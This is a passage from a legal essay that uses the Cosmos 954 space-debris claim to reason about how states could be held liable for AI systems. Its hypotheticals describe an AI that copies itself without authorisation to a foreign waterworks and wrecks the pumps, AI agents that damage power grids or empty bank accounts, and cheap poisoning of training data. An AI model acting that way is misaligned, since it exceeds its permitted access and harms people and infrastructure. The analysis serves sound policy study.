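| I: 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| II: 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

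The Soviet Union paid C$3,000,000, about 50 per cent of the claim and 21 per cent of the full cost. Canada bore the other C$11 million or so.

Most of that gap arose because Canada chose to claim only incremental costs, meaning what it spent beyond what it would have paid for the same people and equipment anyway. The Press' *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979) gives travel, overtime and rented equipment as examples. For a technician who worked extra weekend hours on the search, Canada would claim the overtime but not the ordinary salary.

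This followed from Article XII of the Convention, which is meant only to undo the damage. Canada would have paid the technician's salary even if Cosmos 954 had not crashed. A legal note in the *Canadian Yearbook of International Law*, *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989), calls this a strict interpretation of the article. The same interpretation probably also explains why Canada claimed a much smaller share of its Phase I costs, since in that phase it relied heavily on military crews and aircraft it was already paying for.

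Canada could have argued for more. The aircraft that spent two months looking for uranium couldn't do their usual work, which presumably had some value. Schwartz and Berlin (1982) add in *After the Fall* that Canada would have been justified in asking for interest but did not. Canada also left out the cost of American help, which they put at about 3 million dollars. The United States had never made repayment a condition of helping.

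If a government used Canada's method to claim for cleaning up after a foreign AI system, the claim would leave out much of the cost. Salaried staff at its own cybersecurity agency would do much of the work, and their salaries would not be included, however many months they spent on it.

### Whether the clean-up counted as damage

The debris hurt nobody and destroyed no buildings. Canada's claim was almost entirely for the cost of finding and removing the debris, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Convention covered that.

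Canada's position was that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, which was "damage to property" under the Convention. The search had then limited the damage and restored the land as far as possible. Canada added that international law obliged a victim to keep its losses down, so the cost of doing so was part of the loss. (It also relied on absolute liability as a general principle of law, and on the violation of its sovereignty.)

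The legal scholar Peter Haanappel argued in 1978 that the debris appeared to have done no measurable damage to the environment. In his view, Canada had spent its money preventing harm that never happened, and the Convention's definition of damage did not cover that spending. He accepted that Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which does not define damage, might cover it.

Schwartz and Berlin answer Haanappel at length. They first argue that property is damaged when it becomes less suitable for what people want to do with it. A change in the soil is not damage in itself, since rain that irrigates a rice field may flood a building site. If people reasonably fear that a stretch of tundra is radioactive, they cannot safely travel, hunt or live there, and the land is worth less to them even if its surface looks the same.

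The next difficulty is that most of the area turned out to be clean. Schwartz and Berlin compare this with a case in which an army strays across a border during an exercise, lays some live mines and cannot remember where. The neighbouring state sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. If it had known where they were, it could have fenced off those places and spent far less. But nobody could use any of the land until it had been checked, so Schwartz and Berlin think the neighbour should recover the cost of the whole sweep, even if it had found no mines.

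They also reject Haanappel's distinction between repairing damage and preventing it. A homeowner who puts out a fire that has reached the house can recover the cost. They argue that it would be perverse to deny the owner the cost of a trench that stopped the fire before it reached the house. But they would not expect a state to recover the annual budget of a permanent team for dealing with falling satellites, because no particular launch caused that expense.

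Schwartz and Berlin seem to have the better argument, because otherwise a government that left lethal debris on the ground until somebody picked it up would have a stronger claim than one that removed it. (Berlin worked for a Canadian government department, although the article gives only the authors' own opinions.) Their argument depends on the clean-up being reasonable, and they accept that the Soviet Union could have resisted the claim by showing that removing the debris cost unreasonably more than leaving it where it fell. In its note of 31 May, the embassy had already laid the basis for this defence by stating that radiation levels would generally be safe for the population and that the Soviet Union would have called off such a search on its own soil. Canada could reply that it had found fragments that could kill someone, and that people in Baker Lake had asked officials what the radiation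 would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves.

No tribunal ruled on the question. *Report on Mega-Constellations to the Government of Canada* (2021) still mentions doubts about whether the incident reached the Convention's threshold for damage. Schwartz and Berlin think the Convention probably displaced any broader claim under general international law. If clean-up costs were not damage under the Convention, Canada might therefore have had no other legal way to recover them.

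The Soviet Union's other arguments were weaker. It blamed the satellite's failure on a collision in orbit, which was no defence under Article II. In its reply of May 1979 it also referred to an unintentional emergency landing, possibly hoping to benefit from the rules that let ships in distress enter a foreign port. Schwartz and Berlin point out that those rules protect crews and valuable property, whereas nobody wanted the remains of Cosmos 954. A ship that enters a port in distress may also still have to pay for any damage it causes there.

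Absolute liability made Canada's claim much easier to pursue. Pietkiewicz reports that the precise cause of the failure is still unknown, though it was most likely faulty software in the propulsion system. If the claim had depended on fault, Canada would have had to investigate the control system of a secret military satellite, and it had struggled to get a prompt answer even about the fuel. Under absolute liability, the two governments had to argue only about the damage and the amount of compensation.

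### Three meetings and a protocol

Canada made its claim on 23 January 1979. The reprint of the claim in *International Legal Materials*, *Canada* (1979), gives that date for the diplomatic note, and The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the claim on 25 January. The main text of Schwartz and Berlin's article has 23 March, but one of their footnotes has 23 January. The reprint also mentions a second note of 15 March, which supplied the costs of Phase II and a list of the debris, and the March date may come from confusion with that note. The newspaper's figure of 4 million dollars is close to the amount claimed for Phase I alone.

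The filing date matters because the Convention normally allows only a year to make a claim. Canada filed with a day to spare. A claim first made in late March would have been late even if the year had started with Fedorov's statement on 14 February 1978. The second note only revised the claim, which the Convention allows.

Negotiations began about a year later, and the two sides met in February, June and November 1980. By then either of them could have required a claims commission. Canada had prepared for one by reserving the right to claim its costs and interest on any award, but it never asked for one. The award would not have been binding without Soviet consent, so Canada might have spent another year or more obtaining a decision that the Soviet Union could ignore.

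The two governments signed a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981, just over three years and two months after the crash. The Convention's full procedure might have taken only a few months longer. UNOOSA's *Disintegration of COSMOS 954 over Canadian territory in 1978* (1981) reproduces the text, whose three short articles provide that the Soviet Union pays, Canada accepts the payment, and the protocol takes effect on signature. The protocol does not expressly admit liability or mention the Convention.

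The Soviet Union paid 3 million dollars "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite. Canada had earlier reserved the right to claim for damage that came to light later, a sensible precaution when much of the core was still missing. Under the protocol, it could no longer make such claims, even for damage from the remaining debris.

### Did the Convention produce the payment?

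Schwartz and Berlin call the settlement an important precedent, and there is a good case for that view. At the height of the Cold War, a superpower paid a member of the opposing alliance for an accident involving a secret military satellite, even though no court could have forced it to. Canada had cited a treaty that made the Soviet Union liable without proof of fault, and Canada received payment two years later.

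Pietkiewicz concludes nearly the opposite, that the Convention was never really applied, and even suggests that its provisions are "dead". He points out that the protocol gives no legal basis for the payment, that the two states settled the matter through diplomacy, and that nobody set up a claims commission. The note in the *Canadian Yearbook* also attributes the sum to more than law, citing earlier lump-sum settlements, the length of the negotiations and politics. But it rejects the idea that receiving half the claim shows the Convention's compensation to be inadequate.

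Pietkiewicz goes too far, because the Convention puts diplomacy first and a negotiated settlement is one of the results it was designed to produce. Most lawsuits also end in settlement, and the law still influences what the parties accept. Elsewhere in the same article, Pietkiewicz describes the Convention as a reliable foundation for the settlement.

But the law's influence depends on what happens if talks fail, and here the alternative was an award that might not have been binding. States also pay when no treaty like the Liability Convention applies, as the United States did over the Iran Air flight. The Soviet Union might likewise have paid something to close an embarrassing episode even without the Convention.

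The most plausible explanation is that the Convention made it hard for the Soviet Union to deny owing anything, while bargaining decided how much it paid. Paying half the claim is consistent with this, since the two sides might have agreed on roughly that much if they thought a commission was equally likely to accept or reject clean-up costs. But people also often settle on half just to end an argument, and a single case can't show what share of a claim states usually pay.

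The Cosmos 954 claim did not test state liability for a private operator. The Soviet government had commissioned, launched and operated the satellite for its own navy, so it was paying for damage it had caused itself. It had no company to blame or licence to argue about, and it did not have to explain to taxpayers why they were paying for damage done by a private company. In that respect the case is closer to Crootof's examples of governments paying for harm done by their armed forces than to a claim over a private AI developer.

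At least one government has arranged in advance to pay for some of the damage its launch companies cause. The United States requires licensed companies to carry third-party insurance and caps the required amount at 500 million dollars. Worthy (2025), in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy*, explains that the government covers losses above the required insurance, up to a limit of more than 3 billion dollars, and that the company is exposed to any losses beyond that. If an American rocket did 800 million dollars of damage in another country and the company had the maximum required insurance, its insurer could contribute 500 million and the government the other 300 million. No foreign government has yet tested this arrangement with a claim under the Convention.

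### Debris since Cosmos 954

Schwartz and Berlin quote a 1979 newspaper report that countries had recovered another country's space debris at least 45 times before Cosmos 954. The only casualty in those cases was a Cuban cow. Students in Havana marched to the US embassy with cattle to demand compensation, but there is no sign that the Cuban government made a formal claim.

The American space station Skylab came down in July 1979, while Canada was waiting for the Soviet Union to negotiate, and much of it landed in the Australian desert. NASA's general counsel, Neil Hosenball, had promised beforehand that the United States would pay for any damage and that a claimant would only have to show that Skylab had caused it. He came close to publicly accepting absolute liability, and his statement of it was stronger than anything in the Cosmos 954 protocol. But nobody reported any damage, and Australia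 made no claim.

Cosmos 1402, a Soviet satellite of the same type as Cosmos 954, failed in December 1982. The Soviet Union had by then redesigned the reactor so that its core would separate and break up. According to Pietkiewicz, the remains came down over the South Atlantic in February 1983, and American monitors there noticed only a slight rise in radiation. Nobody was injured, and again there was nothing to claim for.

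In February 2009, Iridium 33, a working private American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian satellite. The collision caused a substantial loss and created thousands of pieces of debris. No state pursued a claim, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*.

Because the damage happened in orbit, the United States would have had to prove that Russia was at fault. It could have argued that Russia should not have left a dead satellite in a busy orbit. Russia could have replied that only the working satellite could have moved out of the way. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026) notes that, with millions of pieces of debris in orbit, the owner of a satellite hit later by the wreckage may be unable to show which object the fragment came from.

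Fault is probably not the only reason for the lack of claims. Schwartz and Berlin suggest that two countries that expose each other to equal risks may do just as well by each bearing its own losses, since claims are expensive and would roughly cancel out over time. The United States and Russia both have many satellites and a lot of old hardware in orbit. Canada had no rockets capable of reaching orbit, so it would have gained nothing from such restraint towards the Soviet Union. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the countries with the largest AI companies would have the least reason to claim against one another.

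In recent years, much of the debris that reached the ground has come from SpaceX, a private company. Science in Poland mentions a piece of a Dragon capsule that fell on an Australian sheep farm in 2022. When SpaceX debris landed on farmland in Canada, the company sent someone to collect it and gave the farmers a small sum. The Orange County Bar Association's *Who Pays When You Get Hit by Space Debris* (2025) argues that SpaceX had no obligation to do this and acted only because it wanted its technology back. The payment gave the farmers little reason to involve their government. Private payments like this could make the Convention look unused even when victims receive something.

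The best-documented payment for space debris since 1981 was made outside the Convention. In March 2024, a 1.6-pound metal part went through the roof of the Otero family's house in Naples, Florida. It came from a pallet of old batteries that controllers had released from the International Space Station three years earlier and that NASA had expected to burn up harmlessly. The family could not use the Convention against their own country, so they claimed against NASA under American law in May 2024. Worthy, who represented them, argued that NASA should be strictly liable, in keeping with US international commitments, and alternatively that it had been negligent. NASA offered to settle after six months and paid the family and their insurer $44,151.22.

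This shows that an agency will pay a modest, well-documented claim fairly quickly. But like the Soviet payment, it was a settlement over a government's own hardware, so we can't tell from it whether NASA accepted the strict liability argument.

The closest thing to a test involving a private company came on 19 February 2025, when part of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launched from the United States on 1 February re-entered over Poland. AFP's *SpaceX debris enters atmosphere over Poland* (2025) reports that an object about 1.5 metres by 1 metre was found in the grounds of a warehouse near Poznań, and a second of similar size in a forest. The first reports mentioned no damage, but according to Universe Today's *When Space Junk Comes Home*, the debris had broken some electrical equipment and a concrete block.

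In principle, this is a simple case for Article II. The damage was on the ground, the launching state was the United States, and nobody seems to have doubted which rocket was involved. It was up to the Polish government to claim. The day after the crash, the defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, promised help to anyone affected. When asked whether the United States should pay, he said it was too early to tell, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish government pledges compensation over Falcon 9 rocket debris* (2025). Ministry lawyers were to decide how to claim and from whom.

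A year later, investigators were still studying the incident. Defence24's *Case of rocket debris in Poland under scrutiny once again* reports that the European Space Agency had invited bids for an investigation. The rule on liability for damage by a company's rocket in a foreign country was clear, but there is no sign that Poland made a formal claim. The Convention's ordinary one-year period for claims ended in February 2026. The likely reason for not claiming is that the damage was too small to justify a diplomatic dispute, and Poland may also have had little wish for one with its most powerful ally.

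In 2025 McGill University's *Space Object Liability Beyond the Space Treaties* still described Cosmos 954 as the only known case of one state claiming against another for damage caused by a space object. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)*, an online reference page last reviewed in September 2026, also counts only one formal use of the Convention. Governments can raise claims privately through diplomatic channels, so there may have been other claims that were never made public, though a large one would be difficult to hide.

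### What evidence would settle it

The lack of claims does not show whether states would pay for damage on the ground. No launching state is known to have rejected a formal claim for such damage, but apart from Cosmos 954, hardly anything has fallen that would have required more of a government than a few hours of a diplomat's time.

A better test would be a case in which a private company's rocket or satellite caused serious damage abroad and the victim's government made a formal claim. If the object that landed beside the Polish warehouse had instead killed several people inside it, Poland would have found it much harder to let the matter drop. If the United States had then paid most of the claim and cited the Convention, that would have been strong evidence that a government will answer for a company. Telling the families to sue SpaceX would have been strong evidence against it. A payment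 by SpaceX in exchange for the families' silence would have left the question open.

A claims commission would provide a different kind of evidence, because its decision would force the launching state to choose between paying a sum it had not negotiated and publicly ignoring a reasoned award. No state has faced that choice. The decision could also settle whether clean-up costs are damage.

The Soviet negotiators' instructions from 1980 would be the most useful evidence on Cosmos 954. If officials advised that the Convention left no way to avoid payment, then the treaty mattered. If they were looking for the cheapest way to end the publicity, Pietkiewicz is closer to the truth than the usual account. Even so, those documents would concern a government paying for its own satellite. Only a claim over a private satellite could show whether states will pay for their companies.

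## Which state would answer for an AI system?

Under space law, the liable state is usually easy to identify, as with the SpaceX debris in Poland, because liability depends on one event, the launch. AI has no equivalent event, so a treaty would have to specify which step in building or using a system makes a state liable.

### Launches and the UN register

A launch happens at a known time and place and is very hard to hide. Launches are also fairly rare. The European Space Agency counts about 7,400 successful launches between 1957 and November 2026, or about two a week on average. A private operator usually needs a government licence, so officials know who is launching what before the launch.

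Under the *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (1975), or Registration Convention, the launching state should then enter the object in its national register and send the UN Secretary-General the names of the launching states and the object's registration number or other designator, date and place of launch, orbit and general function. Anyone can consult the UN's central register. According to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, the UN register began in 1962 as an aid to diplomatic discussions and later became a way of identifying responsible and liable states.

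If several states took part in a launch, they must decide together which of them will register the object. Only a launching state may register it, so an entry shows the victim at least one government that is liable. If the victim has only an unmarked piece of metal and can't trace it through the register, Article VI of the Registration Convention obliges other states, especially those with tracking stations, to help identify it as far as they can.

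A satellite's launching states have the same liability whether or not it is registered. But a victim may take longer to identify them if it is not, and the register is becoming less complete. *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, by McDowell, Jakhu and Jasani, found that states had registered 93.8 per cent of the 7,575 payloads launched by the end of 2016. UNOOSA put the share at about 88 per cent in July 2025 and about 85 per cent in February 2026. The counts may not cover exactly the same objects, and part of the recent fall may be a backlog, since UNOOSA was still processing two dozen submissions in February.

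Some satellites are unregistered because no government accepts that it should register them. In 2002 a French company launched two communications satellites, NSS 6 and NSS 7, which were transferred in orbit to New Skies, a company incorporated in the Netherlands. In a note from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations (*Note verbale dated 29 July 2003*, 2003), the Dutch government denied being the launching state or the state of registry, because people outside its jurisdiction had launched the satellites, but it accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. *Complications*, a companion page to the list by McDowell and colleagues, reports that France left several New Skies satellites out of its otherwise very comprehensive filings, and that Britain similarly disowned satellites belonging to Inmarsat. If NSS 6 fell on a town, France would still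 be liable, because the satellite was launched from French territory.

Governments disagree about how the register should treat satellites sold in orbit. In the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Responses to the set of Questions provided by the Chair* (2012), Germany insisted that a launching state can never give up its liability and cannot transfer the registration to a state that took no part in the launch. The Netherlands pointed out that such a transfer had already happened when Sweden bought a British satellite, Marcopolo 1, and put it on the Swedish register. Dasgupta (2016) observes that after such a sale, one state is liable for the satellite while another controls it.

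Belgium suggested narrowing this gap by letting the buyer's state declare itself a launching state after the event. The victim could then claim against it as well as against the original launching states.

### One AI system and five states

Suppose a company from state A rents a data centre in state B and trains a model there. It sells a copy to a firm in state C, which retrains the model to manage industrial equipment and runs it on rented servers in state D. The system then copies itself without authorisation to the computers of a waterworks in state E and wrecks the pumps, causing $120 million in damage. A treaty forbids this kind of self-replication, and nobody disputes which system was involved.

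The table applies each launching-state test (launching, procuring the launch, and providing the territory or facility) to three events that could take the place of a launch. This assumes that a company's acts count as its state's, as they do for space activities on the prevailing reading of Article VI.

| Test | If training is the "launch" | If release is the "launch" | If deployment is the "launch" |
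|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | A, through its company | A, through its company | C, through its firm |
| Procures | The state of anyone who commissioned the model (here, nobody) | C, if its firm's purchase counts | The state of any customer for whom the firm runs the system |
| Territory | B | A, if the company sends out the copy from there | D |
| Facility | B, or the home state of the data centre's owner | The home state of any platform that hosts the download | D, or the home state of the servers' owner |

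States A and B are liable if training counts as the launch, and states C and D are liable if deployment does. In the second case, A may owe nothing even though its company built the model.

Procurement is the hardest test to apply. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) reports that lawyers have variously defined the procuring state as the one that finances the launch, requests it or benefits from it. During negotiations on the Liability Convention, the United States proposed a test of active and substantial participation, which Japan understood to exclude a state that only manufactured the space object. On Japan's reading, the developer of an AI model that somebody else deployed would be in much the same position as a satellite manufacturer. If benefiting were enough, more than a hundred states could count as launching states for a popular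 chatbot.

The territory test works less well for servers than for launch pads. A rocket leaves from one place, but a cloud provider can move a running system between data centres in different countries. The firm that owns the system might not know which country it was running in at a given time.

A treaty could count all three events instead of choosing one, making A, B, C and D all liable. Under joint and several liability, E could then demand the full 120 million dollars from A, perhaps only because A was the richest of the four. A would have to pay first and argue with the others about their shares afterwards.

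The Liability Convention gives only partial guidance on that argument. Article V lets a state that has paid for damage from a joint launch claim contributions from the other participants, but it sets no formula for the shares. An AI treaty could borrow the formula that Article IV uses for collisions, which divides compensation according to fault, or equally if fault cannot be established. If investigators found that A's company had skipped a test for self-replication and C's company had removed a safeguard, and that these failures were equally serious, A and C would bear 60 million each. If the logs had disappeared and fault could not be established, each of the four states would bear 30 million, including B and D, which had only hosted computers.

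Article V also applies only when states launch something jointly. Governments and companies that take part in a launch know one another and can agree beforehand how to divide liability. A and D may never have dealt with each other, so an AI treaty would have to make them jointly liable without requiring a common plan.

Making more states liable could also leave fewer people able to claim. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, warns that when a space mission has many launching states, one of them may be the victim's own, and the Convention does not cover damage to a launching state's nationals. If part of the AI system ran on a server in E, E might count as a launching state and its waterworks might lose the claim. The drafters would need to remove or narrow that exclusion.

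### AI on board spacecraft

Space lawyers face a smaller version of this problem when an AI system operates a satellite. A report by an International Institute of Space Law working group describes a hypothetical satellite that one state operates, using AI from a company in a second state, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The group's members could not agree on which state would have to authorise and supervise the activity under Article VI. One favoured the developer's state, which is probably the only one able to supervise maintenance and updates. Others favoured the state that deploys and controls the satellite. The report also sets out the argument that developing such software is not a space activity, just as making a satellite's camera is not.

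Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues in McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* that the developer's state would answer for an AI system. He counts work done on Earth as a national activity in outer space if it is primarily directed towards space, and says that developing specialised AI for spacecraft meets that test. He adds that only the developer's state has enough control over the developer to supervise it. *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* (Wedenig and Nelson, 2024) reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion, that the wording of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is open enough to include the developer's state.

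The point about supervision applies equally to AI on Earth. The one about purpose is less useful, even in space, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not have had spacecraft in mind.

These arguments concern responsibility, which is separate from liability. Li points out that the state of an AI supplier is not a launching state, because the Liability Convention covers states that procure the launch of the whole object, not those that supply a component. A victim could still invoke that state's responsibility under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, but the Treaty has no detailed procedure for claims. Li would therefore widen the definition of launching state to include states, and even private companies, that procure or control the AI operating a space object.

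Li fears that victims could otherwise be left without a remedy. This seems exaggerated for damage on the ground, since the launching state must pay even if it had no control over the AI. The fear is more realistic for damage in orbit, where a launching state could argue that the AI made the mistake and that neither the state nor its operator was at fault. Wedenig (2025), in *The International Responsibility of States for AI-enabled Space Activities*, agrees that the liability rules do not suit every case, but thinks existing international law is sufficient and notes that new treaties are difficult to make.

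For damage on the ground, these lawyers are mostly arguing about whether a second state must also pay. An AI system on Earth has no launching state that is already liable, so a badly chosen rule could leave the victim with nobody to claim from.

### Choosing the liable state

If the main aim is prevention, the developer's home state is a strong candidate. Its government can inspect the company's tests and order it to withdraw a model, and liability would give it a financial reason to do both well. It can also tax the company's profits. The company might respond by moving its registered office to a more lenient country, as shipowners do when they register vessels under "flags of convenience". Li cites work by Adrian Taghdiri on the same practice in commercial spaceflight. A treaty could define the home state as the country where the company's managers and most of its researchers work, since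 they are much harder to move than a registered office. But as Wedenig notes for space software, engineers working on one system may be spread over several countries.

The place of training is the closest match to a launch site. Large data centres are visible from above and do not move. But B would be liable for as long as anyone used the model, even though it supplied only a building and electricity. It would probably inspect what its tenants were training, ask A to cover its losses, or refuse to host the training. Developers would then look for a host with looser checks, perhaps one outside the treaty. They could also start training in one country and finish it in another, so that neither was clearly the place of training.

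A third possibility is the state that authorised the model's release. A licence is dated and backed by test results, so E could easily find out who had issued it, and officials would be more careful if their own treasury had to pay for a bad decision. A government might try to escape liability by requiring no licences, so the treaty would need a default rule, such as making the home state liable for any model released without a licence. Developers might also apply to the least demanding regulator. A small state could earn fees from such licences and then be unable to pay a ten-billion-dollar claim. Allowing only the home state to issue the licence would prevent this.

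The deployer's state is the natural choice for red lines on use. If a police force in C used a model for forbidden mass surveillance, C should answer for it, however carefully A's company had built the model. This choice has serious drawbacks for red lines on behaviour. A would have no financial reason to make its developers test for self-replication. A deployer can also move to a lenient country far more easily than a developer can, sometimes by setting up a company there and renting servers.

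For red lines on behaviour, it is probably best to make the authorising state liable, or the home state if there was no authorisation. In the example, A would pay E the 120 million dollars and could then recover part of it from C if the changes made by C's firm had contributed to the crossing. B and D would owe nothing unless they had broken a duty of their own, such as a duty to report large training runs.

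### Open-weight models

This arrangement assumes that somebody still controls the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of that control when it publishes the weights. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, where others could obtain them and run the model independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

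Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", which presumably means it has about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up three terabytes, the memory of about forty 80-gigabyte chips. A household couldn't afford that many chips, but many companies and some criminal groups could, and they would be far too few for inspectors to spot from a satellite.

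Suppose a criminal group in C downloads the model, trains it to break into industrial systems and sets it to attack the waterworks in E. The police in C may never find the group. If releasing a model counts as launching it, China would have to pay, just as a launching state pays for damage caused by a satellite that one of its companies sold to a foreign buyer years earlier. The United States might also have to pay under a loose reading of the facility test, because Hugging Face is an American company.

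However, a satellite has one buyer at a time, and the two governments can agree at the sale on who will bear any losses. Nobody knows how many copies of an open-weight model exist, and the developer cannot recall them. Anyone with a copy can also change what the model can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights, as a precaution against misuse. This would count in China's favour under fault-based liability but would make no difference under absolute liability, even if the criminals had restored the missing skills themselves.

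There is still a reasonable case for making the releasing state pay. It may be the only state E can identify, and its government could have prevented the release. If China expected to pay for such attacks, it would have a reason to make developers test how easily others could retrain a model for harmful purposes. But unlimited liability for everything anyone later did with a model might lead governments to forbid all open-weight releases, including many that pose little danger.

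The Future of Life Institute's bill suggests a compromise. It holds the developer of an open-weight model liable for five years, and only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes. A treaty could make the releasing state liable for a similar period, along with the state of whoever modified the model, if they can be identified. Some victims would still have no claim, as would happen to E if the attackers used a six-year-old copy and hid their identity.

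### Licences and a register of training runs

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs for safety reasons, but a register could also show who has to pay for harm. Each entry could follow the pattern of the Registration Convention and give the developer, the date and place of training, the amount of computation, the model's general purpose and an identifying number. It should also name one state as the first to answer for any harm, so that a victim would not have to work through all the launching-state tests.

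An AI register would need stricter rules on timing. The Registration Convention requires states to report a satellite only "as soon as practicable" and sets no penalty for leaving one out. A missing entry does limited harm in space because a launch leaves so much evidence. An unregistered training run might leave almost none, so registration should come before the run starts. The treaty could also make the home state and the host state jointly liable for any large unregistered run, which would give both governments a reason to check.

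The register would have to record changes made to a system after its release. UNOOSA's model form for satellites has a part for reporting a change of supervision, and a firm that substantially retrained a registered model could file a similar report. The firm's state would then become liable alongside the original state, much as Belgium proposed for satellites sold in orbit. The treaty could also copy the duty to help identify unknown space objects. If nobody could identify an AI system, states with strong cybersecurity agencies, or with the relevant servers on their territory, would have to help the victim trace it.

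Such a register would work best for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips and which few companies can afford. It would miss secret government projects, and it might miss the retraining by C's firm, which could take too little computation to reach any practical threshold. If a small developer's government required no licence and kept no record, E would have to trace the system on its own before it could claim from anyone.

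## What damage could a state claim for after an AI crossing?

Suppose state E has traced the AI system that wrecked its waterworks and identified a state that is responsible for it. E still has to show that it suffered a kind of damage the treaty covers, and that the AI system caused it. Wrecked pumps would be easy to claim for, but many crossings would leave no physical damage.

### Three groups of crossings

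The Liability Convention covers loss of life, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property. Schwartz and Berlin consider this list exhaustive because Article I says damage "means" these things rather than "includes" them. The definition also came out of long and contentious negotiations, so a tribunal would probably hesitate to add to it.

AI crossings fall into three groups: those that have harmed nobody yet, those that cause harm money can repair, and those that cause harm too large or too diffuse to repair. The table applies the Convention's definition of damage to examples of each.

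| Group | Example | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| No harm yet | Testers find that a model can design a pathogen, a capability that a treaty forbids | No |
| No harm yet | A model copies itself to a foreign server, and engineers delete the copy | No, except perhaps the cost of removing it |
| Compensable harm | An AI agent burns out a power grid's transformers, and hospital patients die | Yes |
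| Compensable harm | An AI agent switches off the grid for a day but breaks nothing | Unclear |
| Compensable harm | An AI agent empties foreign bank accounts | Probably, as loss of property |
| Compensable harm | An AI agent erases a land registry | Only if data count as property |
| Too large or diffuse | AI-written propaganda sways an election | No |
| Too large or diffuse | A pathogen designed with a model's help kills millions | Yes, but no state could pay in full |

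A power cut that breaks nothing is a hard case. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1972 report for a US Senate committee, which took the Convention to exclude "non-physical damage" such as electrical jamming. Jamming stops equipment from working without breaking it, as many cyberattacks do. But Schwartz and Berlin count a loss of usefulness as damage to property, and a grid that supplies no electricity has lost most of its usefulness. The Senate report shows only how one government understood the text, so a tribunal could decide either way.

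A state may find it harder to claim for lost income than for damaged property. Suppose an AI agent burns out electrical transformers worth $40 million, and nearby factories lose $300 million in sales. The transformers are plainly damaged property, but the lost sales may be too remote a consequence to count. The Convention leaves that question to international law and "the principles of justice and equity". Canada had wanted the law of the victim's country to set the amount of compensation, and it abstained when the UN General Assembly approved the text. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by listing the kinds of lost income a state can claim for.

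Whether a state could claim for damage to data depends largely on what the AI system did, because erasing data deprives the owner of it, while copying leaves the original in place. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) discusses this for states that attack one another's AI infrastructure. If a spy copies a model's parameters, the model keeps working, but its owner can never recover control of the copy. Corrupted training data may be even harder to claim for. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as 60 dollars, and the resulting fault might not appear for months or years. Until then, the owner would struggle to prove any damage. The best claim would probably be for the cost of checking the data, much as Schwartz and Berlin would let a state recover the cost of searching land that might contain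 mines.

Political interference falls outside the Convention's definition of damage. Schwartz and Berlin think general international law might protect a state's right to decide what happens on its own territory, but they conclude that the Convention does not compensate for interference with that right. If propaganda forced a government to rerun an election, the government would have no claim under that definition, even if it could state the exact cost, because the propaganda had damaged neither health nor property.

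### Crossings that harm nobody

In its statement of claim over Cosmos 954, Canada argued that the satellite's entry alone had violated its sovereignty, regardless of any harm from the debris. Schwartz and Berlin support most of Canada's case but find this argument "extremely weak".

A state might find no precedent for a claim over an AI crossing that did it no harm. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, over crop damage in the United States from a Canadian smelter's fumes, the tribunal required serious consequences and clear proof of injury. In the *Lake Lanoux* arbitration of 1957, the tribunal accepted that a state may alter a river that flows into its neighbour if this does not seriously injure the neighbour. New Zealand argued in the 1970s that fallout from French nuclear tests violated its rights simply by entering its territory. The International Court of Justice never ruled on the point,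 because France promised to stop testing in the atmosphere. Roman, German, French and English law also generally give landowners no remedy for an intrusion that is both harmless and unintended.

Canada had once received money without suffering any financial loss. An American revenue ship sank the *I'm Alone*, a Canadian-registered vessel that was smuggling liquor, and in 1935 the commissioners who heard the case awarded Canada 25,000 dollars, even though the ship's real owners were almost all American. Schwartz and Berlin distinguish this case because the Americans sank the ship on purpose. An accident does not insult a state's dignity, and the satellite's fall on Canada was not an attempt to control anything there.

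The Convention was another obstacle. During the drafting, the Soviet delegate said it should not allow nominal damages, a token sum for a wrong that caused no loss. The US Senate committee's report took the same view.

If an AI treaty copied the Convention, a state could not claim payment for a harmless crossing either. Its case under general international law would be somewhat better than Canada's, because Schwartz and Berlin assume that the debris was a by-product of a legitimate activity, and crossing a red line is not legitimate. In Australia's case over the French tests, Judge Barwick suggested in a dissent that the lawfulness of an intrusion might depend on the activity behind it. A state could use this to argue that a forbidden AI system acts unlawfully as soon as it enters a foreign network. If the state won, it might receive an apology and a promise of better safeguards.

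Governments disagree on whether unauthorised access to a foreign computer is unlawful in itself. According to Kurosaki, France and the African Union hold that it is. Most Western states look for physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty has yet become a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. This debate is about access by states, so the victim of a private AI agent would first need a rule, like Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, that treats the agent's conduct as a state's.

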